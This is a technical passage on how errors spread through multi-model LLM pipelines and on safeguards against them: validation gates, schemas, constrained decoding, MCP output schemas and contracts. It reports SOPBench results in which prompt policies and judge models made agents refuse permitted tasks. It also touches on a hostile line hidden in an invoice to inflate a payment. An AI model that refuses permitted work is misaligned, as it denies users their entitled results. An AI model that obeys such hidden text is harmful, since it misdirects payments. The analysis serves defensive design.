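The reference values also made the gates unusually strong. A company that already had the correct figures would not need a model to extract them. Without such values, a gate has to check the output against the source, which is easiest right after extraction. In the invoice example, a program at the first handoff can search the invoice for "1,840.00" and find that the amount is not there. If another component first adds twenty invoices into one monthly payment, the gate has to break the total down into individual invoice amounts before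 it can check them.

Most of the benefit came from the first gate. It caught 75.4% of the errors, the second gate 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that escaped to predict how many errors would survive all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

This calculation is wrong because all three shares refer to the full set of 346 errors, not just those that had escaped the earlier gates. The first gate caught 261 errors and missed 85. All the gates together caught 266, so the second and third gates found only 5 of the 85 that the first had missed. The remaining 80 errors, or 23.1% of the total, passed every gate, more than twice the predicted share.

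The gates' misses overlapped because the gates compared numbers with the same kind of reference. A figure in a form that one gate could not match was likely to escape the next gate too. Singh and Pawar mention changes of format and unit as causes of misses. This overlap is a common-cause failure, in which safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Adding copies of the same gate would help little, and the multiplication formula overstates their benefit. Of the false figures, 23.1% escaped the gates but only 16.2% appeared in the final reports, presumably because the writer left some out.

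Catching an error did not always repair it. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next model dropped the false figure but did not restore the correct one, leaving the output incomplete. The gates rejected a correct value only once. The version with gates scored lower on quality, at 3.93 out of 5 against 4.44 for the version with an end check. But the score measured internal consistency, so a consistent report about a false figure could score well. The version without checks scored 4.16, which suggests that scores varied noticeably even between versions with no effective safeguard.

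The chains used gpt-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are old as of late 2026, and newer models might lose fewer corrections. Singh and Pawar also did not test handoffs that use structured records instead of prose. A structured record could carry the original figure and its source past the writer unchanged.

### Chains that correct errors

A longer chain does not have to make errors worse. Later models can correct earlier ones, especially when they can see the original task.

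*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains of three models on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor that could see this answer solved the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak recorded each model's answer and traced every wrong final answer to the earliest mistake that no later model repaired. Most of these mistakes came from the planner. Planners' error rates ranged from 0.79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming questions to 40.49% for GPT-4o on AGIEval, a set of standardized exam questions.

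The share of these errors that the later models repaired depended on which models they were. On AGIEval, GPT-4o's plans were wrong about 40% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4 and then Gemini 2.5 Pro took over from it, 9% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 23% when GPT-4o filled all three roles. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, GPT-4o's error rate as the planner was 28.6%, and it was the same after two more passes by GPT-4o.

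Barrak reports repair rates of only 1.27% to 10.01% for the later roles. These appear to be shares of all the AGIEval runs, including those with nothing to repair. As shares of the wrong answers alone, the rates would be considerably higher, so they may not contradict the previous point. The later models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 0.25% to 1.90% of runs.

Barrak also found that structured handoffs, in which each output has a fixed format and passes a validation step, raised accuracy by up to 36 points. The largest gain was on the programming questions with Claude in all three roles, from 61.4% to 97.6%. On LogiQA the gains were below 4 points. The handoffs themselves probably did not produce the largest gain. Claude's plans for the programming questions in the structured chains were already 96% correct, compared with 53.5% when Claude answered alone in the baseline test. Most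 of the improvement was therefore present before the first handoff and may have come from the prompts or the answer format.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors shrank along chains in which each model received the original prompt and all the earlier outputs. They split each response into separate claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them, from 0 (well supported) to 1. In 250 chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last.

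They also tracked what happened to individual claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as false as before, and made 7.3% worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and the chains' overall factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A reader may not miss a sentence deleted from an essay about photosynthesis, but a payment program needs the due date, so a chain that removes doubtful content can cause the program to fail without stating anything false.

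Part of the improvement probably came from the choice of models. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 apparently always ran first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always ran third. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, the final score ranged from 0.263 with Llama last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. But GPT-5.3 also scored higher when it ran last than when it ran first, so it seems to have benefited from the earlier drafts.

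Later models in these two studies had access to the original question, whereas the analyst, writer and reviewer in the finance pipeline had no access to the filing. This may explain much of the difference in results, although the studies also used different models, tasks and measures. Access to the source does not guarantee a correction, because the consumers in the override study had the evidence and still gave up correct answers.

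### Errors in branching systems

Many systems branch. For example, several models may read the same document and send their findings to another model that combines them. An error can then reach the final output by more than one route.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a way to predict this, called REPA. They run a system twice, with and without an injected error, and another model scores how much each component's input and output differ between the runs. From these scores, they estimate how strongly each component passes an error on:

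input change = A × changes in everything the component receives

output change = M × input change

A and M are tables of numbers (matrices) because REPA tracks several kinds of error at once. To predict the effect on the final output, REPA multiplies these factors along each route and adds the results.

How much of an error reaches the final output depends on where the error starts. As a simplified case, treat an error's strength as a single number, and suppose two models read the same document and each passes on 0.6 of any error in it. A third model gives their outputs equal weight. An error in the document then reaches the final output with a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, while an error in only one reader's copy arrives with a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adding more readers would further weaken the error in the single copy but would not reduce the error in the shared document.

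Yu and colleagues tested six arrangements, including chains, voting, debate and a mesh, with three models from the Qwen family. Factual errors in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, while errors at a single component lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

REPA was good at ranking conditions by how strongly they would respond to an error. Its ranking correlated with the measured one at 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the final effect directly from the initial error. REPA's estimates of the size of the effect were only slightly better than that method's. A designer could therefore use REPA to compare arrangements, but could not rely on it to predict how large the effect would be.

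REPA also helped to locate faults. When one component was disabled, REPA identified it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at local changes. In another test, giving retrieved evidence only to a single component selected by REPA used 55% to 60% of the tokens needed to give it to every component. Accuracy was 2 points lower with one model, 4 points higher with another, and more than 2 points lower with the third.

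Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate the risk that each component's answer is wrong after a run has finished. Their method, IE-Prop, allows for consumers that correct their producers as well as those that copy them. It starts with a score b for the consumer's own output and adjusts it for each producer:

log-odds of an error = b + the sum over producers of [(1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁]

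Here r is the estimated probability that the producer is wrong. The adjustment δ₀ applies if the producer is right, and δ₁ applies if it is wrong. IE-Prop derives both from the text of the exchange. δ₁ is positive, which raises the risk, if the consumer seems to have copied a mistake, and negative if it seems to have corrected one.

For example, let b be −2, which corresponds to a 12% risk of error, and let δ₀ be −0.5 and δ₁ be 2. The consumer's risk is about 15% if the producer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and about 38% if the producer has an 80% chance. The consumer's risk then enters the calculation for the next component.

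Carrying the risk along in this way helped slightly in chains of four models. Ganguly and colleagues measured how often the method assigned a higher risk to a wrong final answer than to a correct one, and this score rose from 0.631 to 0.655, where guessing would score 0.5. In a shallow hierarchy, where specialists report directly to a summarizer, the direct exchanges already carried the useful information. The experiments used small models, with at most 4 billion parameters.

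IE-Prop needs the consumer's output, so it cannot stop the consumer from using a bad message. A system could still use IE-Prop to hold back the consumer's answer before the next handoff.

Agreement between models can also mislead. In one arrangement that Ganguly and colleagues tested, every model reads all the earlier outputs. The last model receives three messages, but the models that wrote the second and third had already read the first. If the first was wrong, all three may repeat the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three models that answered independently.

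For branching systems, Singh and Pawar recommend gates where outputs merge and before any component writes to shared memory. Results from Yu and colleagues suggest also placing a gate before an output splits. If the invoice record goes to the payment program, the company's accounts and a cash forecast, a wrong amount enters all three. Comparing the payment with the accounts would not reveal the error, because both came from the same record. A gate that compares the record with the invoice before the split could protect every branch. Neither study tested gates in a branching system, so these recommendations are inferences from how errors spread.

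## What typed outputs guarantee and what they leave open

The models in the finance pipeline passed prose to one another, so a gate had to find the figures in the text before it could check them. Many systems instead pass a record with named fields, and a schema defines what each field may contain. The schema makes malformed output easy to stop, but does much less to stop well-formed output that is wrong.

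### A schema for the invoice record

Developers usually write such schemas in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data in JSON, a text format built from named fields and values. A schema for the invoice record could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["supplier", "amount", "currency",
               "due_date", "source_passage"],
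  "properties": {
    "supplier": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 50000},
    "currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "USD"]},
    "due_date": {"type": "string",
                 "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
    "source_passage": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1}
  }
}
```

The record must contain all five fields and no others. The amount must be a number between 0.01 and 50,000, which excludes "about fifteen hundred" and the credit note for −1480.00. The currency must come from a closed list. The due date must have four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, which still allows 30 February.

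A developer can use the schema in two ways. One is to include it in the prompt, let the model write freely, and have a program check the result. The other is constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing anything that breaks the schema.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick:

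1. Before the model starts, software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which texts are valid records.
2. At each step, the filter compares the text so far with the grammar and marks the tokens that could still lead to a valid record.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the decoder picks from these.

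If p(t) is the model's probability for token t and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Z if t is in A, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the sum of p over all the tokens in A.

Suppose the model has reached the currency field and only three tokens have any real probability. The table shows this step for Harlow Paper's invoice and for one in Swiss francs.

| Invoice | Token | Model's probability | After the filter |
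|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Paper (euros) | € | 0.60 | 0 |
| Harlow Paper (euros) | EUR | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Harlow Paper (euros) | USD | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Swiss supplier (francs) | CHF | 0.90 | 0 |
| Swiss supplier (francs) | EUR | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Swiss supplier (francs) | USD | 0.02 | 0.20 |

For Harlow Paper, Z is 0.40, and the filter corrects a formatting error. For the Swiss invoice, Z is only 0.10. The model identified the right currency, but the schema has no entry for francs, so the most likely result is a valid record in euros. The record doesn't show that the model gave euros a probability of only 8%. If the developer had let the model write freely and checked the output afterwards, the record would have contained CHF, and the check would have rejected it.

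Filtering one token at a time can also make a model record a wrong value. Harlow Paper's invoice gives the amount as 1,480.00. If the model starts copying the amount as written, it produces 1 and then a comma. JSON numbers cannot contain commas, but the filter allows this one because a comma also marks the end of a field. The grammar then requires the name of the next field, so the model cannot write 480.00, and the record has an amount of 1. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which simple forms of this filtering pushed models towards output that was valid in form but worse in content.

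### A valid record with the wrong amount

If the filter works and the model finishes the record, the payment program can rely on the text to parse. Fields will have the right names and types, numbers will be in range, and fields restricted to a closed list will contain only values from that list. A closed list also leaves an attacker no room to hide an instruction, unlike the free text of the source passage.

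None of this concerns whether the values are true. The following record satisfies the schema:

```json
{
  "supplier": "Harlow Paper",
  "amount": 1840.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "due_date": "2027-01-30",
  "source_passage": "Total due: EUR 1,840.00 by 30 January 2027"
}
```

The invoice is for 1,480.00, and the model swapped two digits in both the amount field and the quoted line. If it had quoted the line correctly, the two fields would not have matched, but the schema would still have accepted the record, because JSON Schema cannot compare a number with the text of another field. Detecting the mismatch requires a separate check on meaning. The hostile amount of 14800.00 is also within the permitted range.

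### Restaurant orders in valid form

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured how often models produce valid records with the wrong content. The test, OrderBench, has 300 restaurant orders based on a menu of seven items. Thirty orders are simple, and the other 270 cover nine complications, such as a request to leave something out, an item that is not on the menu, or a conflict with an allergy. A model had to turn each order into a record and mark it as accepted, rejected for safety, or in need of clarification. Li wrote the rules for the right answers by hand.

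Four open models each processed every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider also enforcing it. Each cell below shows the prompt-only figure first and the figure with enforcement second.

| Model | Valid form | Correct orders | Unsafe orders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 15.0% / 14.3% |
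| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 13.3% / 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0% / 2.0% | 45.0% / 41.7% |

An unsafe order was one that the restaurant's system should not have carried out as written. For example, Gemma accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy. When another customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen put avocado in both, which was wrong but did not count as unsafe.

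Gemma's 41.7% is 125 of all 300 orders. Only 120 orders called for a rejection or a question. The results by category imply that Gemma accepted at least 117 of those 120, and the rest of the 125 were acceptable orders that it recorded with an allergen still in them. The schema allowed Gemma to reject an order or ask a question, but it almost never did either.

Enforcement eliminated errors in the form of the records. It also reduced unsafe acceptances by 5.0 percentage points for Llama and 3.3 for Gemma, but had no detectable effect on the share of correct orders from the two larger models.

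The scoring was strict enough that a model failed an order for leaving out a default size, even though a kitchen might have filled it correctly. The orders were synthetic, and stronger models are now available, so the error rates are not estimates for a real restaurant. They do show that a model can score perfectly on form and still get almost any score on content. Li recommends checking each record against the menu and the safety rules before execution, and blocking it if it fails.

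### Values extracted from text, documents and meetings

The task in Singh and colleagues' benchmark is closer to reading invoices. The benchmark gives a model a source, a question and a schema, and compares every value in the resulting record with a reference answer that people wrote or checked. The sources are 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 document images and 115 recorded meetings. The researchers tested 21 models on the passages and documents and 20 on the meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as text, so the test does not measure how well they read a scan or understand speech. The table shows the model with the highest share of correct values for each type of source.

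| Source | Best model | Valid records | Correct values | Records with no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | Under 1% |

The last column matters most for a payment, because one wrong field can send money to the wrong place or at the wrong time. But the benchmark's records are often longer than an invoice record, so they have more chances to contain an error.

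Part of the gap between valid outputs and correct ones comes from the scoring. A value counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so "United States" is wrong where the reference has "American", and a correct list in a different order loses points. A more lenient score that gives credit for shared words was 88.4% for GLM-4.7 on text, 83.7% for Gemma on images and 46.4% for Gemini on audio. Differences in wording therefore explain much of the shortfall on images, but many errors on audio remain even under the lenient score. In one meeting about a product, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned 25 to 35. Exact matching is the right standard for values such as age ranges, amounts and due dates.

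The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. Newer models that reason before answering may do better, so these figures are more useful as evidence of the gap between valid form and correct content than as estimates of current error rates.

Singh and colleagues repeated the audio test on three models with the provider enforcing the schema. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. The share of valid records rose by almost 10 points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. True constrained decoding should make every finished record valid, so a developer cannot assume that a provider's schema setting guarantees valid records.

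### When enforcement makes answers worse

For small models, enforcing the schema can lower accuracy. Ray (2026) tested this in *The Constraint Tax* on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or phone. In the main experiment, three models attempted 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Compared with only including the schema in the prompt, enforcing it raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

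The loss of usable answers was much smaller than this suggests, because many of the correct answers without enforcement came in a form that a program could not use. The larger change was in how the failures appeared. Per 1,000 problems, the approximate results were:

| Schema | Valid and right | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt only | 120 | 495 | 385 |
| Enforced | 110 | 890 | 0 |

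A simple format check would have stopped the 385 invalid outputs. When the format was enforced, nearly all of them became wrong answers that would pass the same check.

In a second test, one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, the only error was the length of the meeting. For example, one request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180, which the schema accepted because it required only a whole number of at least 1.

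Ray suggests letting the model solve the problem first and then putting the answer into the schema. In a smaller experiment with four models, this gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% when the models wrote directly into an enforced schema. Enforcement can help even at this size. SmolLM2, another of the three models in the main experiment, became more accurate with it because it was poor at producing JSON unaided.

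The effect may not extend to large models. Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model Ray tested, still lost 15.3 points, but enforcement made little difference to GPT-OSS 120B in OrderBench or to the three models in the audio test. A company can test its own model by running the same invoices with and without enforcement and comparing the amounts.

### Frontier models and complicated schemas

Real schemas are often messier than those in a benchmark. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) collected 93,695 requests from users of a program that extracts data from web pages. They then ran GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 2,761 test requests from a filtered part of this collection, using the providers' schema features with the strict setting off. GPT-5.6's outputs followed the schema in 98.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 98.3%. On the 32 most complicated schemas, GPT-5.6's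 rate fell to 84.4%.

Claude's provider also rejected 245 of 1,301 schemas (18.8%), excluding requests that hit a rate limit. The rejection rate rose from 4.5% for the simplest schemas to 91% for the most complicated, most often because the schema was too large or exceeded a limit when the provider tried to translate it. The researchers' program then retried in a mode that requires JSON but does not enforce the schema. A deployed system with the same fallback would lose the guarantee on its most complicated records, possibly without anyone noticing, unless it also validated the results.

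Three of the researchers checked the content of 100 records from GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, against the web pages. All 100 followed their schemas, because the researchers had already discarded those that did not. The three reviewers still had to correct 272 of the 858 values (31.7%), and 77 of the records needed at least one correction.

GPT-5.6 also followed the schema in all 100 cases. It scored 0.986 out of 1 for choosing the right fields, but only 0.595 for the values in them. The second score measures similarity of wording, not the share of values that were correct. The comparison favored GPT-5-nano because the reviewers had started from its drafts.

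### Cut-off replies and invented values

A schema can require a field, but the output can still be incomplete, for example when the reply reaches the model service's token limit. Constrained decoding guarantees only that the text so far could still become a valid record. If the reply to the Harlow Paper invoice stops after the digits 148, the closing bracket is missing and the text will not parse. Li left a fifth model out of OrderBench because it often ran out of tokens, and Brach and colleagues list cut-off replies among the causes of invalid output in their data.

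This failure is visible unless a program tries to repair the broken JSON, for example by adding missing brackets. With a single invoice record, the schema would still catch the problem because the currency and due date are missing. But suppose the model returns a list of records for a file with two invoices, and the reply stops partway through the second. A repair that drops the unfinished record and closes the list produces valid output with one invoice missing. Model services generally report why a reply ended, so a program can detect replies that reached the limit. Rejecting those replies is safer than repairing them.

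Required fields create the opposite problem. Some invoices have no due date, perhaps because a separate contract sets the payment terms. The schema above still requires one, so under constrained decoding the model can't leave it out. As with CHF, the filter removes the right answer, here "none", and rescales the probabilities of the remaining dates.

Making the field optional would let the model omit the date, but the payment program could not then tell whether the invoice had no date or the model had overlooked it. An explicit value for "unknown" avoids this:

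```json
"due_date": {
  "anyOf": [
    {"type": "string",
     "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
    {"enum": ["not_stated", "unreadable"]}
  ]
}
```

The payment program then needs a rule for each value. It might look up the supplier's usual terms if the date is not stated, and hold the invoice for a person to review if the date is unreadable.

Both sides need to agree on how to write a missing value. When Brach and colleagues had GPT-5-nano redo extractions that other models had done earlier, the originals marked missing values with the text "NA", while the new records used an empty value or null, JSON's marker for no value. This difference accounted for 22.5% of the values that changed. A program that looks for null would accept "NA" as the name of a supplier, because it is valid text. The models also often disagreed about whether a value was available. In another 15.3% of the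 changes, the new record supplied a value that the original had marked missing, and in 13.8% the reverse happened.

Offering "unknown" does not ensure that a model will choose it, as Gemma's orders showed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, measures how often models guess instead of admitting that they do not know. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

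The rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. If two models each fail to answer 400 questions correctly, a rate of 4% means 16 wrong answers and a rate of 51% means 204.

Leading models differ by about this much. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, before a revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy.

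These rates do not predict how often a model will invent a due date, because the questions test what a model remembers, whereas an invoice reader has the document in front of it. They are still a reason to test the "unknown" option with invoices that lack a date. The test should also include ordinary invoices, because a model that marks every date as unreadable would still satisfy the schema.

### Output schemas in the Model Context Protocol

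Components that come from different organizations need a shared way to declare their schemas. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A server offers the tools, and a client calls them on the model's behalf. *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's 28 July 2026 version, allows a tool to declare an output schema but does not require it. If a tool declares one, the protocol requires the server to return structured results that follow the schema, but only recommends that the client validate them.

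The server may be an ordinary program, and the protocol does not require constrained decoding. A declared schema also does not guarantee that values have the intended meaning. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool returns a temperature, which the schema defines as a number. The unit, Celsius, appears only in a description, which a validator does not enforce. A server that returned a mild day's temperature as 72, in Fahrenheit, would pass validation, much as the thruster file for Mars Climate Orbiter could have passed a format check despite using the wrong units.

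According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version lets output schemas use any keyword in the 2020 edition of JSON Schema, including the "anyOf" that the "unknown" option needs. This flexibility creates a risk because the schema comes from a server that the client may not trust. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) therefore bars programs from automatically fetching parts of a schema from outside addresses and recommends limits on schema depth and validation time.

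Every result must now also carry a label, either "complete" for an ordinary result or "input_required" if the server needs more information. "Complete" means only that the server has finished its reply, so a tool that found just one of two invoices in a file would still return a "complete" result. If a server uses an older version of the protocol and omits the label, the client must treat the result as "complete".

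Many tools declare no output schema. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey from June 2026, examined the code of 22 popular servers. Eighteen returned only text, sometimes with JSON inside it, and three returned structured results. The remaining server defined output schemas, but a software layer removed them before they reached the client. The servers were selected to illustrate different approaches, so these counts do not show how common each approach is among all servers. The text-only servers complied with the protocol, since output schemas are optional.

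A server can also declare a schema and then fail to follow it. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a user reported that an Xcode tool returned no structured result despite declaring a schema. A client that validates results would notice the omission. If it used the accompanying text anyway, it would fail open, and the model would receive unvalidated output.

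## Contracts on meaning, completeness and order

A schema can check that the amount is a number, but not that it matches the invoice. To check meaning, a gate has to compare the record with something outside it, such as the invoice, a list of suppliers or the current time. Other requirements apply to a whole run of work, for example that every item is finished and that the steps happen in the right order.

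### A contract for the invoice record

Suppose Harlow Paper's invoice lists 1,200.00 for paper and 280.00 for delivery, which add up to the total of 1,480.00. The company could require the following clauses to hold before the payment program uses the record:

| Clause | What the gate compares | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is in the registry | The supplier field and the list of approved suppliers | Code, if the names match exactly |
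| The amount and currency appear in the source passage | Three fields of the record | Code, once it allows for formats such as "1,480.00" |
| The source passage appears in the invoice | The record and the text of the invoice | Code, if the invoice is text and not a scan |
| The line items sum to the total | Figures in the invoice and the amount | Code for the sum, often a model to find the items |
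| The record is recent enough | The time of reading and the current time | Code |
| The source passage states what the company owes now | The passage and the rest of the invoice | Judgment, by a person or a model |
| The company ordered and received the goods | The invoice and the company's own records | Code if order numbers match, otherwise judgment |

Different errors violate different clauses. If the model records 1840.00 but quotes the invoice correctly, the amount does not appear in the quoted passage. If it swaps the digits in both the amount and the quotation, the two agree, but the quoted passage does not appear in the invoice. The hidden line with a demand for 14,800.00 is harder to catch, because a program that searches all the text in the file will find it there. The line items still sum to 1,480.00, so the record fails the clause on their sum unless the attacker has also hidden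 a line item for 13,320.00. An invoice from a registered supplier for goods that nobody ordered can satisfy every clause except the last.

Schuler similarly separates clauses that a running program can check directly, such as a timestamp or an explicit policy rule, from clauses on calibration and shared meaning, which need statistical tests, past data or offline validation. When a company replaces its model, the new one may follow the same schema but make different mistakes, so the company has to collect the statistical evidence again. Schuler proposes giving each contract a version number and logging which version and which clauses each decision relied on.

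The company also has to decide what happens when a clause fails. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes software that checks the input and output of each call to a model. If the output fails, the software sends the error message back to the model and asks for a correction, up to a fixed number of attempts. Retrying is risky when a clause compares two fields that the model wrote. A model told that the amount is missing from the source passage can satisfy the clause by rewriting the passage, and only the comparison with the invoice would expose this.

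When the attempts run out, Leoveanu-Condrei's software can return a safe default or fail open by returning the model's unverified output. Either way, a failed contract never stops the system. A payment program should fail closed and withhold the payment, because an unpaid invoice is easier to correct than a payment to the wrong party.

### Assumptions and guarantees over a whole run

Preconditions and postconditions describe one call. An assume-guarantee contract covers everything a component does during a run. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, set out the general theory, and Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply it to agents that call tools. The contract is a triple:

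C = (V, A, G)

V is the set of variables that the contract mentions. A is the set of behaviors that the component may assume of its environment, and G is the set of behaviors that it guarantees in return. A behavior is a sequence of values of the variables over time. A component satisfies the contract if

behaviors of the component ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

A component satisfies its contract if every run either meets the guarantee or breaks the assumption. Suppose the invoice reader assumes that each file holds exactly one legible invoice. If a file holds two, the reader can return anything without breaching its contract. Somebody therefore has to check the assumptions as well as the guarantees.

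A contract can itself also be faulty. It is consistent if some component could satisfy it (G ∪ (not A) is not empty) and compatible if some environment could (A is not empty). A contract with no assumptions that requires every amount to be above zero for the payment program and below zero for the accounts is inconsistent, because no record can meet both requirements. A contract that assumes a single-page file with the payment terms on page two is incompatible, because no such file exists.

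These tests catch only outright contradictions. A rule that every record must contain a due date copied from the invoice passes both, because the reader can comply whenever the invoice has a date, but the reader will break the rule at the first invoice without one. ContrAgent, the software that Xiao and colleagues built, also tests whether all the contracts in a library can hold at the same time, and lists the smallest groups that conflict.

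### Four conditions for joining two components

Two sound contracts may still be incompatible. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives four conditions for a handoff from component A to component B, using a handoff invariant, which is a fact that holds at the handoff.

| Condition | Formal version | A violation in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| The types fit | Type(Post_A) ⊆ Type(Pre_B) | The reader emits the text "1,480.00", and the payment program expects a number |
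| The postcondition implies the precondition | Post_A and the invariant imply Pre_B | The reader guarantees the supplier's name as printed, and the payment program needs a supplier in the registry |
| The policies do not conflict | Allowed_A ∩ Prohibited_B = ∅ | The reader may convert francs to euros, and the payment program's policy forbids conversion |
| Recovered states are still acceptable | Every state of A after recovery satisfies Pre_B | After a crash, the reader starts the file again and emits a second record for an invoice that the program has already paid |

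The second condition is Hoare's rule for joining programs, with the invariant added. Here the invariant is that the supplier is in the registry, which the reader cannot guarantee but a gate can establish by looking the supplier up. The reader's postcondition and the gate's result together then imply the payment program's precondition.

The fourth condition is necessary because Bhardwaj and colleagues let an agent break some rules briefly. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but the agent may recover from violating a soft constraint, within limits set by three numbers, p, δ and k. The probability that the agent breaks no hard constraint during a session must be at least p. The probability that the agent always recovers in time must also be at least p, which means that whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to that level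 within k steps. Recovery can pass an error to a later component. If the reader fills in a missing due date with today's date, it meets its own soft constraint again but gives the payment program a false date.

The four conditions give a yes-or-no guarantee. To calculate a probability for the whole chain, Bhardwaj and colleagues need a fifth condition, that the components fail independently, but their own tests contradict it.

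Components can also depend on each other in a circle. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the example of two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent must be safe whatever the other does, neither can choose 1. But if the second agent commits to 0, the first can choose 1, which may be the best outcome for both. Two payment programs face the same problem when they share an account with enough money for only one large payment.

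Such commitments can depend on one another, so approving them one at a time is unsafe. Adalat and colleagues check the whole set together before any agent may rely on it. Their method needs a finite model of the environment and of each agent's possible actions. Such a model is available for a simulated warehouse but rarely for language models that write free text.

### Contracts on order

Some violations appear only in the order of steps. A company might allow an agent to look up a supplier and then pay an invoice, but not to pay the invoice first. ContrAgent records an agent's tool calls as a trace and checks it against formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until".

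| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (not pay U check) or G(not pay) | No payment before a supplier check |
| G(pay → F enter) | An entry in the accounts follows every payment |
| G(number of payments ≤ 1) | At most one payment in the session |

ContrAgent turns each formula into a small state machine that reads the trace one call at a time. Before a tool runs, ContrAgent tests the proposed call. If the call would violate a formula in a way that no later step could repair, ContrAgent blocks it and returns a message that names the contract and, where possible, the missing step.

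Under the second formula, the entry may still come after the payment, so the contract stays active with an obligation pending. At the end of the session, ContrAgent prompts the agent to meet its pending obligations, and any still unmet count as failures. ContrAgent reports broken assumptions separately, so an operator can tell a mistake by the agent from a fault in its surroundings.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Company policy permits some tasks and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks per field.

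| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model that judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Putting the policy in the prompt and using a second model made the agent safer mostly by making it refuse too much. Both methods also depended on the model's ability. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the policy in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. But under ContrAgent, the weaker agent also completed fewer permitted tasks (68%).

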